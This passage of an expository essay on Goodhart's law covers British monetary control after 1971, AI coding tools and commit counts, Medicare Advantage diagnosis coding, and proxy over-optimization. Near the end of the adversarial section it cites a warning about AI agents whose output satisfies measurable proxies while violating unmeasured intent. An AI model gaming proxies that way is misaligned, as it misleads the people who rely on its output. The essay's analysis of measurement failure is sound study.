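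In the earlier model of noisy scores, options that score 4 have an average goal value of 2. If a clerk picks options at random and changes their recorded scores to 4, their average goal value stays at 0, the average for all options. An institution that had learned from its files that options scoring 4 average 2 would expect the change to raise the goal value to 2, but it would gain nothing.

The clerk's error is causal by Garrabrant's test, because it disappears if the institution only picks options that already score highly. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of choosing among algorithms by their results on some test inputs, which doesn't affect how well they perform. Garrabrant thinks people often avoid naive versions of the error, such as eating caviar to become rich. When someone has to act on a proxy, he suggests first checking that it causes the goal.

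That check isn't always enough. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator that uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building many windmills in one area can change the wind there so much that even an accurate model no longer applies.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of intervention, in which the institution acts on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, on an intermediary between them, or on the proxy itself.

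Their example of a shared cause is skill at taking tests, which helps pupils in any exam. Suppose a school uses a practice exam to predict results in the final exam, and a teacher trains this skill until every pupil has mastered it. Results in both exams improve, but the practice exam now predicts the final less well, because pupils no longer differ in the skill that linked the two. If each result is the sum of the shared skill and a separate influence, and the skill and both influences have equal variance, the correlation between the exams is 0.5 before the training and zero afterwards. Using the practice exam to find pupils who need help would then be no better than picking pupils at random.

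An intermediary is a variable through which the goal affects the proxy. In a software company, the quality of a code change affects whether a reviewer approves it, and approval determines whether the company merges it into the product. The share of changes merged is therefore some indication of quality. If the company tells reviewers to approve everything, that share rises to 100 percent and no longer indicates quality, though the changes may be as good as before.

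A teacher who alters grades intervenes on the proxy itself. Manheim and Garrabrant add that this example is causal only if the teacher is the one using the grades as a measure. If the teacher answers to a ministry that relies on the grades, the same act is adversarial.

In all three cases the failure comes from acting on the measure, not from a mistaken belief about causes. An institution may wrongly believe that a proxy causes the goal when a third factor causes both. Manheim and Garrabrant write that if the institution only chooses by the proxy, this mistake can worsen the regressional or extremal form but cannot produce the causal form.

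### British monetary control after 1971

The case Goodhart had in mind involved several changes at once. In the 1960s, the British authorities controlled bank lending mainly by setting ceilings on it. The clearing banks, the large high-street banks, also fixed their interest rates through a cartel. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls that dissatisfaction with the ceilings was widespread, partly because they froze the structure of the banking system and pushed lending into less efficient channels.

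Meanwhile, the Bank of England's economists had found that they could use real incomes, prices and interest rates to predict how much money people and firms would hold. If this relation was stable, the authorities could manage without ceilings. They would raise interest rates on government debt, people would move money out of bank deposits to buy it, and the money stock would grow more slowly. The money stock was the proxy, and the goal was to control spending and inflation.

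The authorities published their reform, Competition and Credit Control, in May 1971, and it took effect by September. It abolished the ceilings and the cartel and relied on interest rates and financial markets to control credit.

In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche (1974) tested whether the old relation still held. He fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the predictions were too low in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of them, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which would happen in about one quarter in twenty if the equation were still valid. The equation for M1, a narrow measure that excludes time deposits, had errors that large in only two quarters. Between the third quarter of 1971 and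 the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 percent, M3 by about 75 percent, and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100 percent.

Hacche favoured the explanation that the reform had changed how banks behaved, though he also considered whether the equations had been wrong from the start. The clearing banks were competing for large deposits for the first time. In the five quarters to the end of 1972, private customers outside the banks increased their holdings of certificates of deposit, a tradable kind of large deposit, from about £420 million to £1,470 million. Canada's money stock had behaved in much the same way after the country abolished a similar cartel in 1967.

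Goodhart explains that economists had left the spread between interest rates on loans and deposits out of their equations because it had been constant under the cartel. After the reform, banks competing for market share raised their deposit rates while keeping lending rates down. Most companies had both deposits and unused overdrafts, and could pay a bill from either. As the spread narrowed, it became cheaper to borrow and keep the deposit, so bank lending and M3 both rose even if companies bought nothing extra.

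At times in 1972 and 1973, the spread between lending and deposit rates turned negative for the banks' best customers. A company that could borrow at, say, 10 percent and deposit the money at 11 percent made a profit on the difference. Officials called this the "merry-go-round", and every million pounds borrowed and deposited this way added a million to M3.

The authorities made this worse when they called for special deposits, which obliged banks to place funds with the Bank of England and were supposed to leave them with less to lend. According to Goodhart, the calls narrowed the spread further and gave companies more reason to join the merry-go-round. In the first half of the 1973/74 financial year, M3 rose by £3.7 billion, an annual rate of almost 30 percent and about £1 billion more than officials had forecast. An official study at the time attributed perhaps a third of the excess to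 the merry-go-round, but it found that underlying credit had also grown considerably faster than expected.

Goodhart still believes that much of the growth in M3 was artificial and meant little for the real economy. He accepts that monetary factors aided an unsustainable boom and that ministers were unwilling to raise interest rates. Inflation later peaked at over 25 percent, but he doesn't estimate how much of this was due to money and how much to oil prices and wage indexation. At the end of 1973, the authorities partly returned to direct control with the "corset", a scheme Goodhart helped devise, which penalized banks for bidding for additional interest-bearing deposits. It was in force for most of the period until 1980.

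The relation broke down when the authorities replaced one system of control with another, which is closer to Goodhart's original wording of the law than to the popular one. Neither Hacche nor Goodhart attributes the failure to people trying to hit a target for M3.

### The Lucas critique

The breakdown also illustrates the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, governments compared economic policies using statistical models fitted to past behaviour. That behaviour was partly a response to the policies in force at the time, so a new policy could change it.

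In a simplified version of the British case, suppose companies hold deposits of 100, minus 10 for every percentage point of spread. While the cartel keeps the spread at 2 points, deposits are 80, and an equation that leaves out the spread fits perfectly. When the spread falls to zero, deposits rise to 100 while the equation still predicts 80. The companies are following the same rule, but the equation only described what that rule produced when the spread was 2 points.

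Lucas's remedy was to model the rule itself. Hacche tried something similar by refitting his M3 equation to data up to the end of 1972. Without an interest rate on large deposits, the new equation implausibly implied that money holdings would never settle at any level. When he added the rate on certificates of deposit from late 1971, the fit improved and the results were more believable. He still warned that behaviour in 1972 and 1973 might be a poor guide to the future.

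Nobody could have estimated this effect before the reform, because the cartel had fixed relative interest rates for decades and there were no data on what would happen if they moved. Lucas's remedy therefore requires knowing how people will respond to conditions that may never have occurred. Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett had found that imposing ceilings had no significant effect on M3, so the Bank suggested to the Treasury that removing them might also have little effect. Goodhart now says that this might have been true if the cartel had not ended at the same time.

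However, the Bank could foresee the danger without knowing its size. In February 1971, Goodhart warned colleagues that M3 would mislead them after the reform, because people would move money into bank deposits for reasons that had little to do with the economy as a whole. He recommended watching M1 instead and considering whether to keep a power to cap deposit rates. The Bank's paper to the Treasury toned down the first suggestion and omitted the second. M1 then stayed close to what earlier research had predicted, so an institution that cannot model people's reactions may still be able to choose a proxy that those reactions affect less.

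Goodhart's law covers more than the Lucas critique, which depends on people responding to a policy. Steele's restriction on wedding rings, for instance, fails to reduce births because couples have children anyway. Goodhart suggests in *Goodhart's law* that his version spread widely because its presentation seemed simpler than the Lucas critique's.

### Causal or adversarial?

In a broad sense, the British case fits Garrabrant's view that the original law is mainly adversarial, because banks seeking market share and companies seeking interest together broke the relation that the authorities relied on. But there's no sign in either account that they wanted M3 to rise or cared that officials were watching it. A company would have made the same profit on the merry-go-round if the Bank had never measured M3. The banks and companies were responding to interest rates, whereas someone who games a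 measure responds to the fact that it is being used.

The case also passes Garrabrant's test for the causal form. If the Bank had left the ceilings and the cartel in place and only picked out the quarters in which M3 grew slowly, nothing in these accounts suggests that the relation would have broken down. I would therefore classify the case as causal, with the intervention working through the banks and companies. It doesn't exactly match any of Manheim and Garrabrant's three diagrams, because the spread was an additional cause of M3 that the old system had held constant and the reform allowed to vary.

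The causal form requires something that acts on the world, but whatever acts doesn't need a goal. If a computer had followed a formula that called for special deposits whenever M3 grew by more than 10 percent a year, the spread would have narrowed in the same way. A program that moved a company's money to wherever it earned the most would also have joined the merry-go-round. Only the judgement that the measure failed requires a goal, such as stable prices.

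### AI tools and software output

A company that gives programmers AI tools is acting on a common measure of their work, the amount of code they produce. When people wrote all the code, a programmer who made more *commits* (saved sets of changes) had usually done more work. An AI tool can raise the number of commits without increasing the amount of useful software as much.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this gap among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to about 180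 percent. Projects increased by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent.

The figures of 180 and 30 percent cover different sets of tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents cannot release software directly. A fairer comparison uses only the agents that work alongside developers, which raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

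Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for the work people still have to do. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

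The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

An employer who judged the benefit of AI tools by counting commits would therefore greatly overestimate how much more software its developers released. Commit counts became less informative even though no one had set a target for them, because the tools raised some kinds of output much more than others. Releases did increase, however, so activity was still somewhat connected to output. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses.

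*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that sells to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

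The researchers looked for signs that developers had met the target without doing more work. If developers had split their work into smaller pieces, pull requests would have shrunk, but the median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. Developers were active on only about one more day a month. Output rose little when the company announced the target. It increased mainly as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. This is good evidence against gaming, but He and colleagues stress that it doesn't show what the added code was worth.

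The company also changed what a merged pull request meant. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically. These changes to review resemble an intervention on an intermediary, because review is how the quality of a change affects whether the company merges it. The merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 percent, but we can't conclude from this that quality held up, because the standard for merging may have changed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes is better evidence, since it depends on problems found after merging, and it fell slightly. It can still miss defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

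The target also didn't include spending or reviewers' workload. Monthly spending per developer on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, and the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

Neither study can show whether setting a target made activity a worse measure. Demirer and colleagues did not study targets, and everyone at the company studied by He and colleagues had the same target. To find out, researchers would need to compare companies that adopted the same tools with and without a target, and measure what the extra code did for customers.

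## Whose goals does it take to game a measure?

One company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests, which gave them a reason to inflate the count, though He and colleagues found little sign that they did. Goodhart's law takes its adversarial form when people exploit a measure for their own ends. Those ends can be ordinary ones, such as a bonus, a job or a bigger share of the market.

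### Two kinds of adversary

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial form into two families by the source of the agent's motive. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent already has its own goals and exploits the institution's use of the measure. In a *cobra effect*, the institution creates the motive by rewarding a high score. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, about British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people were breeding them.

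In the model of adversarial misalignment, the institution's measure is again its goal plus an unrelated error, X. The agent has a separate goal, A, and favours cases in which A × X is high. Suppose a city buys from the highest-scoring bidders, and presentation adds 10 points to half the bids and subtracts 10 from the rest, regardless of quality. An official who wants his friends to win draws up the shortlist. He keeps his friends' well-presented bids, for which A and X are both positive, and strangers' badly presented bids, for which both are negative, so A × X is positive in each case. Even if friends and strangers each make up half the shortlist, so that it looks fair, a stranger's bid must be more than 20 points better in quality than a friend's to beat it.

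The official used noise already in the measure and didn't change any bid or score, so his scheme works through the regressional form. Other agents work through the extremal form, as banks did when they designed securities to score well on credit-rating models. An applicant who bribes a clerk to raise a score works through the causal form.

For cobra effects, Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as the old goal plus the institution's measure. A teacher who cares about her pupils and gets a bonus for their exam results now wants both to help them and to raise their results. If she keeps weak pupils out of the exam, she is selecting, which can make the regressional or extremal form worse. Giving pupils the answers is an intervention, so the failure is causal.

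In the causal version of Goodhart's law, the agent often finds another cause of the measure, one that nobody had noticed or that had stayed constant until then. In the Hanoi rat-tail scheme, that cause was breeding. A tail was good evidence of one less wild rat until the bounty gave people a reason to breed rats.

### How Medicare pays for recorded illness

A large American example of a cobra effect involves health insurance. Medicare is the public insurance programme for people 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can use traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join Medicare Advantage, in which it pays a private insurer a fixed amount per person. In 2025, 34.9 million people were in Medicare Advantage, or 55 percent of those eligible, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly status report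 of the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. MedPAC projects that the government will pay Medicare Advantage insurers $615 billion in 2026.

If insurers received the same amount for everyone, they would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The government's goal is therefore to pay more for people who will probably need more care. It can't observe future costs, so it uses a *risk score* as a proxy. The calculation works as follows:

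1. Doctors and hospitals record diagnoses during the year, and the insurer submits them to the government.
2. The government sorts the diagnoses into categories. If a person has several related conditions, such as different stages of kidney disease, only the most severe counts.
3. Each category has a value based on what such patients cost in traditional Medicare. The government adds these values to one for age, sex and similar characteristics, then rescales the total so that the average person in traditional Medicare scores about 1.
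4. It reduces every Medicare Advantage score by 5.9 percent, because insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does.
5. The following year, it pays the insurer a base rate multiplied by the score.

MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. His age and sex were worth $6,726 a year and his diabetes $1,284, so his insurer would have received $8,010. Adding vascular disease to his record would have raised the payment by $3,620, or 45 percent, to $11,630. The government has since narrowed the vascular category, but other diagnoses still pay well. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, gives a hypothetical example in which an insurer with a base rate of $12,000 reviews a man's medical chart and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity. In 2026, the diagnosis adds 0.186 to his score before adjustments. Dividing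 by the rescaling factor of 1.067 and taking off 5.9 percent leaves 0.164, worth $1,968 a year. The insurer receives this money whether or not it spends any more on the man's care.

Whether a diagnosis appears in a patient's record depends partly on illness and partly on how hard somebody looks for it. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, which gives them little reason to list every condition. Medicare Advantage gives insurers a strong reason, so they change how much effort goes into finding diagnoses, which had been fairly constant in the data behind the risk score. Some pay doctors to confirm diagnoses the insurer has already identified. Many also use health assessments, some of them in members' homes, and chart reviews, in which staff search medical records for diagnoses that doctors didn't report. According to MedPAC, diagnoses that appeared only in these assessments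 and reviews brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023, or 8 percent of all payments.

### The size of the excess

MedPAC estimates excess coding by comparing people in Medicare Advantage with people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and institutional status. It assumes the two groups are equally ill on average and attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding. For 2026, it projects Medicare Advantage scores will be about 10 percent too high. The 5.9 percent reduction leaves them about 4 percent too high, which will cost Medicare $22 billion.

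The gap was larger in 2023, when MedPAC put it at 17 percent before the reduction. Between 2024 and 2026, the government phased in V28, a new version of the risk model that drops or limits diagnoses that insurers recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. In 2024, the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it, so a uniform reduction penalizes some and leaves others with most of their gain.

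Coding accounts for less than a third of the $76 billion that MedPAC thinks Medicare will overpay in 2026. A larger amount, $57 billion, comes from what it calls favourable selection, meaning that people who join Medicare Advantage would have cost less than their scores predict even if insurers had added no diagnoses. This can happen without gaming, for instance if people who seldom go to the doctor are happier to accept an insurer's limited choice of doctors.

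Insurers dispute the coding estimate. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), an article by their trade association, AHIP, argues that CMS, the government agency that runs Medicare, rejected MedPAC's figures when it kept the reduction at 5.9 percent. But 5.9 percent is the legal minimum, and MedPAC notes that CMS has never used its power to go higher. Keeping the minimum again is weak evidence of what CMS thinks the true gap is.

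Buck (2026) makes a stronger argument in *MedPAC*, a memorandum for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance. She cites an analysis by CMS leaders that found excess coding of only 1.5 to 2 percent, compared with 10 percent in an earlier MedPAC estimate. KFF explains that the two figures are based on different risk models. The CMS analysis calculated what the excess would have been in 2022 under the newer model, V28, while the 10 percent is based on the older model that Medicare was actually using. Both figures are net of the 5.9 percent reduction, so the MedPAC figure comparable to the CMS result is its 4 percent for 2026.

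KFF considers these two estimates consistent because excess coding tends to grow when the rules stay the same. Fiedler (2026) makes the same observation in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*. An increase from just under 2 percent in 2022 to 4 percent in 2026 would average a little over half a percentage point a year. MedPAC measured growth of 0.7 points between 2023 and 2024 under the older model.

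Buck is right that these are only estimates. In March 2025, MedPAC projected a gap of 16 percent for that year, before the reduction. A year later it revised this to 12 percent, mainly because newer data showed a larger effect from V28 and slower growth in coding. The size of the excess is therefore uncertain, but Correa and Patil write in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* that few people dispute its direction.

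### Complete records or inflated ones?

An insurer that records more diagnoses may be inventing illnesses, or it may be listing real ones that traditional Medicare misses. MedPAC says that both happen and that it's often impossible to tell which from the available data. Medicare can overpay in either case, because it set the value of each diagnosis using traditional Medicare's incomplete records.

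Suppose traditional Medicare covers 200 people. Half have a certain condition and cost $8,000 a year each, while the other half cost $5,000, for a total of $1.3 million. Doctors record the condition in only 50 of the 100 people who have it. The 150 people without a recorded diagnosis cost $6,000 on average, because 50 of them are ill. The risk model sets a basic payment of $6,000 and adds $2,000 for the diagnosis. These payments add up to the right total for a similar group whose doctors record the condition equally often. But if an insurer covers 200 similar people and accurately records all 100 cases, it receives $1.4 million for people who cost $1.3 million, an overpayment of almost 8 percent.

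There is also evidence of false diagnoses. The inspector general of the US health department audited diagnoses at 30 or more Medicare Advantage contracts and found that medical records did not support 70 percent of the diagnoses. For acute stroke, the figure was 96 percent. The auditors concluded that these patients should generally have been recorded as having had a stroke in the past, which adds nothing to the payment. The auditors chose diagnoses with a high risk of error, so these figures don't show how common false diagnoses are overall.

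Laboratory tests can be used to compare patients' health without relying on billing. MedPAC cites Oseran and colleagues (2025), who used test results and medical records to compare people in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. Diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. However, Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that in the data that determine payments, insurers reported obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare, and one stage of chronic kidney disease 56 percent more often. Much of the difference in the payment data therefore probably doesn't reflect a difference in health. The comparison can't show whether insurers reported too many cases or traditional Medicare reported too few.

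How an insurer searches is also informative. Suppose a set of charts is missing 100 correct diagnoses and includes 100 incorrect ones. Correcting both kinds of error leaves the total number of diagnoses unchanged, but looking only for missing ones adds 100, even though each addition is correct. Several lawsuits allege that insurers have reviewed charts this way, looking for new diagnoses without checking the ones they had already submitted.

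### AI in chart review and note-taking

An AI tool can carry out a one-sided search without having a stake in the result. MedPAC puts the average value of an extra diagnosis, among the 20 most common categories, at about $3,400 a year. If a person's time to read a chart costs $50, a review pays for itself when the chance of finding such a diagnosis is above about 1.5 percent. If software cuts the cost to $5, a chance of 0.15 percent is enough, which makes many more charts worth searching. The $50 and $5 costs are invented, but they show how a cheaper search could raise recorded severity while the insurer's goal stays the same.

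How much this has happened is unknown. MedPAC reports that some insurers and their contractors use AI to find the charts most likely to bring in money, but its sources for this date from 2020. KFF calculates that chart reviews raise payments for one in six Medicare Advantage members and says that some reviews use AI. Neither estimates how much AI adds to payments. From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that insurers haven't linked to a visit with a doctor or other provider, and it expects this to lower payments by 1.5 percent. KFF warns that the saving could be smaller if insurers try harder to find a visit to link each diagnosis to, which software could also help them do.

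There is more evidence on *AI scribes*, programs that listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. Fuller notes can support more diagnoses or a higher charge for the visit.

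Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined visit charges at six health systems that adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. New rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose the level of an office visit, so scribes may not explain all of the rise. Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, an interview with Trilliant's chief research officer, suggests that the cause is more accurate documentation rather than deliberate overbilling. These figures also measure visit levels, which don't enter a Medicare Advantage risk score.

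A study at the University of California, San Francisco compared doctors who adopted scribes with doctors who didn't. The adopters saw 2.8 percent more patients, and insurers rejected the same proportion of both groups' claims. A paid claim shows that the insurer accepted the note, but the note may still overstate how ill the patient was. The lead author, Jay Holmgren, says it remains unclear whether the doctors' gains came from providing more care or from coding it differently. The doctors also worked in one health system and chose whether to use a scribe.

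In private hospital insurance, insurers complain about heavy coding because hospitals gain from it and insurers pay. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, a post on a medical-coding blog, summarizes an estimate by Blue Health Intelligence, the data company of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. Hospital costs per member rose by 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and the company attributes about a fifth of the rise to heavier coding, concentrated in 10 percent of hospitals. Dashevsky (2026) describes one insurer's audit of a hospital system with unusual coding, where fewer than 20 percent of the patients coded with anaemia after childbirth met the clinical criteria. That looks like inflated coding, but the auditors picked an outlier, and the audit doesn't prove that AI produced the wrong codes.

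Scribes can also make records less complete. HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) reports on a trial in which 31 doctors used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes. Reviewers checked 356 of the notes and found that the most common error was accidental omission. If the omitted detail is a chronic illness, the patient's risk score falls.

Billing is heavier at some health systems that adopted AI scribes, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that the scribes caused this or that the records became less accurate. GAO calls the overall effect on spending uncertain and says there are few independent studies of accuracy. To find out how much of the heavier billing reflects more complete records and how much reflects inflated ones, researchers could check a sample of AI-assisted records against laboratory results and later treatment, counting both the diagnoses the tools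 wrongly added and those they missed.

### Gaming without a gamer

Medicare Advantage insurers know that diagnoses bring in money. But a measure can also fail in ways that look like gaming when nobody is trying to exploit it. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows this with a computer simulation of competing laboratories.

Each simulated laboratory tests hypotheses, most of which are false, and publishes its positive results. Laboratories differ in how much effort they put into each study, and more effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. From time to time a laboratory closes, and a new one copies, with small random changes, the methods of a laboratory that has published a lot. Nothing in the model lets a laboratory choose its methods, fabricate data or detect that publications are being counted.

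A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this is enough. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, and every laboratory detects 80 percent of the true ones. A careful laboratory tests 100 hypotheses and mistakes 5 percent of the false ones for true. It publishes 8 true findings and, on average, 4.5 false ones, so 36 percent of its findings are wrong. In the same time, a hasty laboratory tests 150 hypotheses and mistakes half of the false ones for true. It publishes 12 true findings and 67.5 false ones, so 85 percent are wrong. The hasty laboratory has published more than six times as many findings, so new laboratories will copy its methods.

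In the simulation, effort declined over the generations and the share of false findings rose. Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat each other's studies, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost far more than a publication was worth. This slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it.

The result depends on the assumptions that hasty work produces more publications and that publications determine whose methods spread. A university that read its candidates' papers closely would weaken the second assumption. The model also can't predict how quickly real research would deteriorate. Smaldino and McElreath collected reviews of statistical power, a study's chance of detecting a real effect, from about 60 years of behavioural science and found that power had not improved, despite repeated calls for larger studies. This is consistent with their argument, although habit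 or a lack of money could also explain it.

The model resembles the adversarial form but isn't an example of it, because no agent has goals that differ from the institution's. Haste is an additional cause of publications, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that selecting on a measure with such a cause makes the regressional form worse or leads to the extremal form. The extremal form fits better here, because repeated copying can move methods far outside their original range. Real researchers do have goals. When one cuts corners to get a job, that is a cobra effect, because the researcher is responding to a reward. The resulting papers may look just like those of a colleague who learned hasty methods in good faith.

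Timing may help distinguish deliberate gaming from blind selection, since people who understand a reward usually respond to it much sooner than blind selection does. The distinction also affects which remedies work. Punishing cheats would change nothing in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, because it contains no cheats.

Both processes can affect the same measure. MedPAC gives an example of two Medicare Advantage plans that cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month. One records fewer diagnoses, has an average risk score of 0.97, and receives $15 per member per month for extra benefits such as dental care. The other has a score of 1.03 and receives $52. Members who compare benefits will tend to choose the second plan, even if its score is higher only because its doctors happen to keep fuller records. Heavy coding could therefore spread through the market without any insurer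 intending it, although some insurers pay doctors for each diagnosis, which shows that they do intend it.

In all these cases, any goals belong to people or firms. An AI system with its own goals would be another party, whose aims might differ from its user's. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn of AI agents whose output "satisfies measurable proxies while violating unmeasured intent". Such output could mislead the insurer or hospital using the agents.

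## When does harder optimization of a proxy start to harm the goal?

A stronger search always helped in the earlier model of noisy scores, which assumes that errors follow a normal curve and that the proxy relates to the goal in the same way at every score. If either assumption fails, higher scores may, past some point, come with lower goal values. This can happen because raising the proxy further uses up something else the goal depends on, or because the highest scores come mainly from very large errors.

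Whether optimization has harmed the goal also depends on the point of comparison. A hospital that keeps cutting its recorded waiting times may end up with worse care than it had halfway through, but better care than it had at the start. Some of the results below show only that an institution would have done better to stop earlier, while others show that it would have done better not to optimize the proxy at all.

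### Two routes to extremal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relation between proxy and goal can break down at extreme values. In *model insufficiency*, one relation holds everywhere, but the institution has learned an oversimplified version of it from ordinary cases. Suppose a firm uses weekly hours of training as a proxy for team performance, and *h* hours of training improve performance by *h* − 0.05*h*². If no team in the firm's records trained for more than two hours, the squared term never exceeded 0.2, so a straight line fits the records well. But the benefit peaks at 5 with ten hours of training, half of what the line predicts, and falls to zero at twenty hours. A firm that selected the teams with the most training could pick some that trained so much they had little time to work.

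In a *change in regime*, the institution has learned the correct relation for ordinary cases, but a different one holds at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so measured speed no longer predicts damage in the same way. The relation between wind speed and height also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, which is the lowest part of the atmosphere, where friction with the ground slows the wind.

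Better analysis of ordinary cases could in principle correct the firm's mistake about training, although the curve is hard to detect in such a narrow range. It would not help with the wind, because measurements near the ground contain no information about what happens higher up. Both errors can arise from selection alone, without any intervention.

### A limit on what is possible

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an abstract example in which a proxy and a goal are correlated and normally distributed, but only combinations inside a large circle around the average can exist. Someone draws options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At first, drawing more options improves both the proxy and the goal. With enough draws, though, the chosen option lies near the point on the circle's edge where the proxy is highest and the goal is only average.

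For example, suppose the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 3 standard deviations. Options with a proxy score of 1 have an average goal value of 0.8. Options with a proxy score of 2.9 would average 2.32 without the circle, but within it their goal values can be at most 0.77, and their average is lower still.

| Proxy score | Draws needed to find one this high | Optimization strength (bits) | Average goal value at that score |
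|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 2.1 | 130 | 7 | 1.45 |
| 2.6 | 5,000 | 12 | 1.18 |
| 2.9 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.58 |

The goal value peaks after about seven bits of selection. The next thirteen bits remove more than half of the gain. At the maximum score of 3, the goal value is 0, the same as for an option picked at random. A wider circle would delay the decline but not prevent it.

Checking the correlation would not reveal the problem in advance. So few options lie near the edge that the circle only reduces the correlation across all options from 0.80 to about 0.77. An institution with a few hundred past cases would find that the proxy had worked well at every score it had observed.

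### Features that nobody measures

The circle example assumes a limit on what can exist. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives a similar decline from limited resources. In its model, the world has several good attributes, and the goal depends on all of them. Resources are finite, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and a process keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible. The paper calls this process a robot but assumes only that it raises the proxy.

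They prove that if the process settles at a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that could raise a measured attribute, so the proxy could not yet be at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the proxy. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the two attributes in the proxy start at 3 each and the other two at 6 each, for a total of 18. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the minimum is 0, full optimization takes both attributes in the proxy to 7.1 and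 the other two to 0. This raises the proxy from 6 to 14.1 but lowers the total from 18 to 14.1. In their own simulation, the total rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Whichever two attributes they put in the proxy, full optimization eventually caused a loss.

Optimizing a proxy can push an unmeasured attribute to its minimum without harming the goal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case in which one attribute counts twice as much toward the goal as another, and both take the same resources to produce. If the proxy measures only the more valuable attribute, maximizing it also maximizes the goal, because all the resources are best spent on that attribute. Any claim that optimization does harm therefore needs a further condition besides the unmeasured attribute reaching its minimum.

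Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, nobody can keep sacrificing one attribute forever and make up for it with others. Formally, for any level of the goal, however low, the states that reach it within the resource limit must form a closed and bounded set when one ignores the attributes' minimum values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this condition holds and an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough, fully optimizing an incomplete proxy can push the goal below any given level.

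### Neth's example

Neth tests this condition on a case with two features, *x* and *y*, which could stand for happiness and beauty. The goal is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and neither feature can fall below 0. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The goal reaches its maximum of about 6.64 when both features are about 3.32.

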